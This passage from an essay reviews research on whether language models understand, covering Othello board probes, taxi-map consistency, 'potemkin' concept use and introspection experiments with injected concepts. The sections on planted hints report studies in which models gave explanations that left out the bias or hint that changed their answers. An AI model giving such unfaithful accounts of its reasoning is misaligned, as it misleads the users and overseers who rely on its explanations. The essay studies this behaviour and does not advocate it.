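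| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

If the network represents whose disc it is and whose turn it is, the disc's colour depends on the combination. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of these two facts gives the right colour for all four combinations. However, the probe can read "mine" and "yours" directly, and since it can calculate so little, the network must have already done most of the calculation.

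Probes can't show that the network uses the board it represents, so both teams intervened. They changed the activations to represent a board on which a disc had a different colour or had never been played, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board but not on the real one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes this as confirmation that the representation helps cause the predictions. Li and colleagues were a little more cautious, writing that the internal board could control the network "in certain situations".

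I find this the strongest evidence in the debate, because the same test can't be run on the sceptic's example of jet streams. The climate model has no jet-stream variable that one could change to see what happens.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue from the layout of the squares. When they reduced the directions that their probes used for the 64 squares to two dimensions, neighbouring squares came out next to each other in rows and columns. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had found a fainter, more jumbled layout even with probes trained on randomly transformed lists of moves, and Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the network uses the layout.

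In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other models by training seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. This makes it unlikely that the board representation was peculiar to one network, though it doesn't show that all seven models use these features in the same way.

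Nanda and others noticed that even the original network seemed to use its board less in the last few moves, when a simpler method may be enough. Other researchers found narrow rules inside the network. One rule updates certain squares only if somebody plays A4 while particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares towards the end. The internal board may therefore be partly the product of many such rules, each covering a small share of positions.

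### A map with impossible streets

The term "world model" often refers to an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that a system uses to produce its outputs. A network's representation of the Othello board is a good candidate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) looked for another in networks trained on turn-by-turn New York taxi routes.

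The networks were very good at predicting valid routes, but Vafa and colleagues pointed out that a network with a coherent map must also make consistent predictions. Two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination ahead should allow the same next turns. The networks often broke this rule. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The networks also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

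Chen and colleagues think this makes it difficult to credit such a network with model-based understanding of the city. It is less clear whether the network had a faulty map or no map at all, because the researchers drew the map from its outputs, and either kind of network could produce an impossible one. Either way, its success on ordinary routes was poor evidence that it would find valid routes when a road was closed.

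Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, perhaps because experts play a narrower range of moves. This result complicates another of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. Li and colleagues had found that the predictions of a network trained on championship games depended on squares all over the board, while those of a network trained on random games depended mainly on the discs that made a move legal. Beckmann and Queloz see the broader dependence as a sign that the network takes in the board as a system. But a network can respond to distant squares because experts do, and still represent the rules less coherently than one trained on random games.

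### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, and they don't claim that the best one produces all the model's answers. They compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise.

When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of many sports, including football. The name separately raises the score of basketball and lowers those of other sports. The answer comes from these effects combined, much as Haiku combined two calculations to add 36 and 59.

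The mechanisms in these examples work together, but mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers identified a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments. Other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can overwhelm this circuit, so a model can get the logic wrong despite having a mechanism for it. For example, a model is more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than an equally valid argument, based on absurd premises, that some apples are institutions.

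In 2025, Merullo and colleagues found a more general way to separate such mechanisms. They measured how much a small change to each part of a model's weights increased its average error across many inputs. Parts that mattered only to a few inputs had little effect on this average. When they removed those parts, the model lost much of its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

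Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too. But they think people can also notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that cover many cases. Language models seem to lack this kind of central control. Beckmann and Queloz may overstate how often people use it, since people also tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. Either way, finding a good circuit in a model shows that the model can answer in a principled way, but somebody still has to check whether that circuit produced a given answer.

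### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more general definition. A system understands a property of a target, he proposes, if it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model that is adequate for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without merely memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target.
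- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Bridge principles are whatever links the numbers inside a system to things outside it. In a network that predicts where Mars will appear, they include the rule for turning a date into a number of days and the rule for interpreting two outputs as a position in the sky. They needn't involve language or consciousness.

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses the idea of compression. Let $L(D)$ be the length of a complete list of the data, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of the corrections that the hypothesis still needs. The hypothesis compresses the data if

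$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

In an invented example, recording 1,000 measured falls at 10 bits each takes 10,000 bits. If the equation for falling takes 500 bits to write down and each fall needs a 3-bit correction for air resistance, the total is 3,500 bits. A table of the falls saves nothing because it still lists every measurement in full.

Freeborn adds that predictions should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the background of a photograph, because compression alone isn't enough. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow also compresses its training data. Understanding comes in degrees on this view. Tycho Brahe could use his records to predict the position of Mars a short time ahead. Kepler could derive positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity, so each understood more than the last.

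Freeborn's first example is a small network that learned the shape of a ring doughnut. He gave it 262,144 points in space, each with a number that was zero on the doughnut's surface, negative inside it and positive outside. The training data didn't mention a hole. Afterwards, a program traced where the network's output was zero and covered that surface with small triangles. For any closed surface of this kind, one can find the number of holes from the corners, edges and faces:

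$$\text{holes} = \frac{2 - (\text{corners} - \text{edges} + \text{faces})}{2}$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Corners minus edges plus faces is 2, which gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0 holes. For the network's surface, the same sum was 0, which gives (2 − 0)/2 = 1 hole, as it should.

Freeborn concludes that the network has some understanding of the doughnut's overall shape, but his own rules make this doubtful. He says an analysis that only the investigator carries out, such as a probe trained afterwards, may be evidence about a system but isn't part of its competence. Yet he describes the tracing program once as part of the system and once as the investigator's tool. If it is a tool, the network only assigns numbers to points, and it is Freeborn who works out that the doughnut has a hole.

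The Mars example has a related difficulty. One network learned to predict positions in the sky directly from dates in Brahe's records. It picked up real regularities, including the loops that Mars seems to make, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit. A second system had Kepler's geometry built in and had to learn only the details. It found a period of 687.05 days, compared with a modern value of about 687, and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, compared with 0.093. These are good estimates, but the system couldn't have discovered that planets move in ellipses, because it had no other kind of path to choose from. Freeborn grants this but replies that Kepler also searched among a limited range of curves.

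His clearest case is his own version of the network that adds modulo 113, which also moved from memorising sums to a general method.

Based on such cases, Freeborn proposes that current networks have real but "fractured" understanding. The quantities they represent often don't match the natural variables of the subject. They don't derive what they know from more basic laws. Their competence also tends to consist of many pieces that each work in a limited range, instead of a few principles that work everywhere. He cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a network, using only even numbers, to repeat the number it received. The network correctly repeated other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

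This hypothesis would explain why a system can do hard tasks well and fail at easy ones. But it fits almost any mixture of success and failure, so it predicts little until somebody can identify where a particular network's understanding fails. The taxi researchers came closer to doing this, because their test predicted that the network would have trouble with detours.

### Whether the words are about anything

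Freeborn mostly sets language models aside because he thinks they raise two separate questions: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world. Many critics would say no to both. They argue that a model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words, and that nothing in the text connects "tree" to trees. Philosophers call this connection grounding. Some critics think grounding requires senses and a body, and others think it requires an intention to communicate.

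Holger Lyre replies in *"Understanding AI"* (2024) that grounding has more than one source. As Defays summarises it, words can have causal grounding through chains of causes that lead back to things, functional grounding through their roles within a system, and social grounding through their use among people. Lyre concludes that language models have a little of each, and so understand language in an elementary sense.

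Defays argues for something similar, which he calls a weak form of referential understanding. He says models have no perceptual access to the world but can build internal structures that act like references to it. Othello is one of his four examples. In another, the philosopher Thibaut Giraud asked a model trained only on text to draw a sheep with simple graphics commands, and the result was recognisable. In a third, ChatGPT produced a plan for stacking a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, with the heavy, flat objects at the bottom. In the last, Defays took a method for representing words and applied it to sequences of notes. The resulting representations reflected the notes' pitch, although the method had no information about it.

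The sheep and the eggs are weak evidence, since online text includes drawing commands for animals and discussions of the egg puzzle, which Microsoft researchers made well known in 2023. The music example is better, because the structure must have come from the order of the notes. But structure alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. An ordering from low to high would fit the floors of a building as well as it fits pitches, and the network's internal board would fit a game played with coins on a tiled floor as well as it fits Othello.

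The board presumably represents Othello because the network learned from Othello games. The objection therefore gives a defender reason to appeal to causal history, which Chen and colleagues list as an optional requirement. Language models have such a history, since they learned the word "strawberry" from people who had eaten strawberries. People today can likewise refer to Napoleon without having met him, because others wrote and talked about him. A critic can answer that anyone who reads about Napoleon has at least met other people and seen ordinary objects such as hats. Many models now also learn from photographs or use tools that act on the world, so the complaint about learning from text alone applies to fewer of them, though Searle would say that a camera only supplies more symbols.

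Defays himself asks how anyone can be sure that a system has a representation like ours just because it behaves as if it did. It might rely on some other structure that people can't read. For Othello, researchers could change one disc on the network's internal board and check that the predicted moves changed to match. Defays reports no such experiment for the sheep or the eggs.

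## Whether a system that explains itself understands itself

Researchers can also investigate what a language model understands by asking it to explain its answers. Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 described a correct way to add and matched what a person would have said, but it was a poor account of the steps Haiku had used. A self-explanation can therefore reflect a grasp of the subject, knowledge of the process that produced the output, or only skill at producing plausible accounts. Researchers can't tell which from the wording, so they have to test for each separately.

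### Defining a concept and using it

A student who says that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables has probably understood what a haiku is. Teachers can rely on this because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will write haikus that all have the same fault. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests designed for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do.

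They call a minimal set of questions a keystone if only people who have understood the concept can answer all of them correctly. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct verdict on a statement or example $x$ (1 for valid, 0 for invalid), and $f(x)$ the model's verdict. The model has "potemkin understanding" if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in the keystone, but } f(x) \neq f^*(x) \text{ for some other } x.$$

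The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. Guessing gives the right classification half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing.

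| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. This is roughly the reverse of Brandom's parrot, which applies "red" correctly but can't say anything about what the word means.

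The weak point of the study is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. A student can recite a proof without following it, for example. If people can also define a concept correctly without understanding it, a model that does so is failing in a way that people do too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection with stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers also give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be better evidence.

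In a second procedure, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded its own answers. One model correctly said that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It then marked this answer wrong. Models failed to give the expected grade in about 31% of cases, which the researchers double to get a potemkin rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound, because a model can approve its own mistakes. However, the model in the cousin example may have miscounted the generations, which wouldn't show that it has the wrong concept of a cousin.

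Which models do worst also depends on the measure. When models judged whether their own examples fitted a concept, OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent, with an incoherence score of 0.03, while GPT-4o scored 0.64. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the second procedure, with a potemkin rate of 0.66 compared with 0.46. The two tests probably measure different failings. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but for these models a good definition was weak evidence that they could use the concept.

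### Reasons that people make up

Psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked the shoppers whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

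Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases rely on common ideas about why anyone would make such a choice, rather than observing the causes of their own. In another experiment they described, students judged a job applicant, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview. Except for judgements of her intelligence, the students' accounts of what had influenced them matched outsiders' guesses better than they matched the actual influences.

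Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people lack direct access to the mental processes that produce a result, not that they know nothing about their own minds. A person usually knows what she is looking at and what she wants, and she may know an intermediate result, such as the 21 she gets while working out (4 + 17) × 2.

A genuine self-report therefore must be correct, and the state or process it describes must have caused it in the right way. A shopper who had read about the experiment might correctly say that she chose the stockings because they were on the right. But if she was only applying what she had read, she would know this about herself in the same way she knew it about other shoppers.

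Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a model's report about itself accurate if it is true and grounded if it depends on the internal state it describes. If a model calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to, the report is accurate but not grounded. Researchers can test for grounding by changing the internal state and checking whether the report changes too. MYCIN's printed lists of the rules it had used were both accurate and grounded.

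### Planted hints

The stocking experiment works because the researchers knew about an influence that the shoppers didn't report. Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason before answering. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). This and similar biases reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin's team read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

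One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model's explanation was that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the bias, its explanation was that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and it labeled the sentence implausible. The bias changed the answer, and the model generated new reasons to support the changed answer.

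Later "reasoning models" write much longer chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave such models questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

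A model may have been influenced by both the hint and the argument it wrote down. An explanation that leaves out the hint can therefore be partly true, but it is incomplete, and a reader who sees only the argument will get the wrong idea of what the answer depended on.

The result depends partly on how simple the hint is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without writing out the steps, the models' written reasoning nearly always showed that they were using it. In such cases, the written reasoning is part of the process that produces the answer, whereas a simple hint can affect the answer without leaving a trace in the text. The percentages in Anthropic's study are also a poor guide to current models, because the two reasoning models it tested date from early 2025.

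### Planted thoughts

Hint experiments reveal what models leave out. To find out whether a model can ever report an internal state correctly, Lindsey created one artificially. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation:

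$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations in one layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a reply as successful only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text.

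At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The successful reports are accurate, since they name the right concept, and grounded, since they depend on the injection. This is more than the shoppers managed, though the model was reporting a much simpler fact.

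Most trials failed, however. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean was calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Successful replies often included extra details, such as a description of a thought as "a gentle intrusion". The experiment provides no evidence that these details are true.

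An injection could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The objection may still apply to other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports Godet's finding that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards yes even when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3. But the model still detected injections at better than chance when the task didn't require a yes-or-no answer.

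*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the experiment on open models with 500 concepts and traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features, which the researchers call gates, normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates many earlier features, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

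The version of Gemma trained only to predict text couldn't distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one, and reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time in both. Another model, OLMo, first showed the ability when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from how the model learned to describe itself, and better training might produce more accurate reports.

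A model can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. When Lederman and Mahowald replicated the experiment in open models, the models could often detect an injection but made up its content. Lindsey injected random directions into Opus 4.1, and it occasionally reported a thought, but the words it named followed no clear pattern.

A single reply can combine a grounded report with an invented reason. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the model's reply himself, for example with "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said no. It was more likely to say yes if he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer seems to depend partly on what it had been about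 to say. But the model also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

People can also give mistaken explanations of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the photograph they hadn't chosen. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

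### What a model can put into words

If models can report some internal states, the next question is which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a Claude model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

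$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The activations $h_{\ell,t}$ belong to position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ to the same or a later position. The researchers used this average to derive a direction for each item in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

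When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When researchers replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered rugby. They also split the model's ordinary representations of concepts into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. This gap is partly expected, because they had chosen the J-space directions for their effect on words.

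The model also uses these states to work things out, which is more informative. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", it has to identify the spider first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. A report that the model had been thinking of a spider could therefore be true and be caused by the state it describes.

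But the model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. When it continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it starts new lines in about the right places, although no count of characters appears in the J-space. If someone asks for the length of a line, a count does appear there. In one example, the model answered 46, but when the researchers changed counts in the forties to the sixties, it answered 65. The same change had no effect on where it started new lines.

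The model can give the right line length without reporting the representation that controls its line breaks. The report and the line breaks presumably depend on the same earlier information, but the researchers could make the report false without changing the line breaks. However, their method finds only concepts that a single vocabulary item can express, so it may miss a count stored in another form.

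The arithmetic example fits Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between results and processes. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space one after another, and interventions confirmed that the model computed them in that order. If the model reported computing 21, then 42, then 49, its report could meet both conditions. But it might still be unable to report how it had added 4 and 17.

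Claims about experience are harder to assess. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents, the models described their own streams of consciousness in more detached, mechanical language. Their descriptions of how a person feels on opening an unexpected letter changed in the same way. The J-space seems to help models write about experience in general, so the result doesn't show that their accounts of themselves depend on special access to their own states.

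Gurnee and colleagues based their study on global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

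### From self-report to self-understanding

A car's oil warning light can meet both conditions for a true report, since it correctly indicates low oil pressure and the low pressure causes it to come on. But nobody thinks the car understands its engine. To understand itself, a system would also have to grasp how its parts or states depend on one another. For example, it might be able to say whether it would have given the same answer without a hint.

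One experiment that Lindsey discusses comes closer to this. Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights. One version might give a flat's ceiling height much more weight than its distance from work. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common ideas about what people want in a flat.

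This is the best evidence here that a model can describe how it makes decisions, but it doesn't show what causes the description. Training might have produced both a way of choosing and a separate, matching self-description. Morris and Plunkett call it "causal bypassing" when an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state the report describes. To rule this out, researchers could change the weights the model uses for its choices, without further training, and check whether its report changes to match.

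People, too, may often fail to explain their own thinking accurately. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about many of our own thoughts by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. If he is right, someone can fail to explain their own thinking and still understand many other things. A child can understand addition but describe badly how she added two numbers, so a model's false account of its steps doesn't show that it fails to understand arithmetic.

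When people explain themselves by applying general ideas about how people think, they will often be roughly right, because those ideas come from observing people. Language models learn largely the same ideas from human writing, but may reach their answers by very different methods. A model's plausible explanation of itself is therefore more likely to be wrong than a person's.
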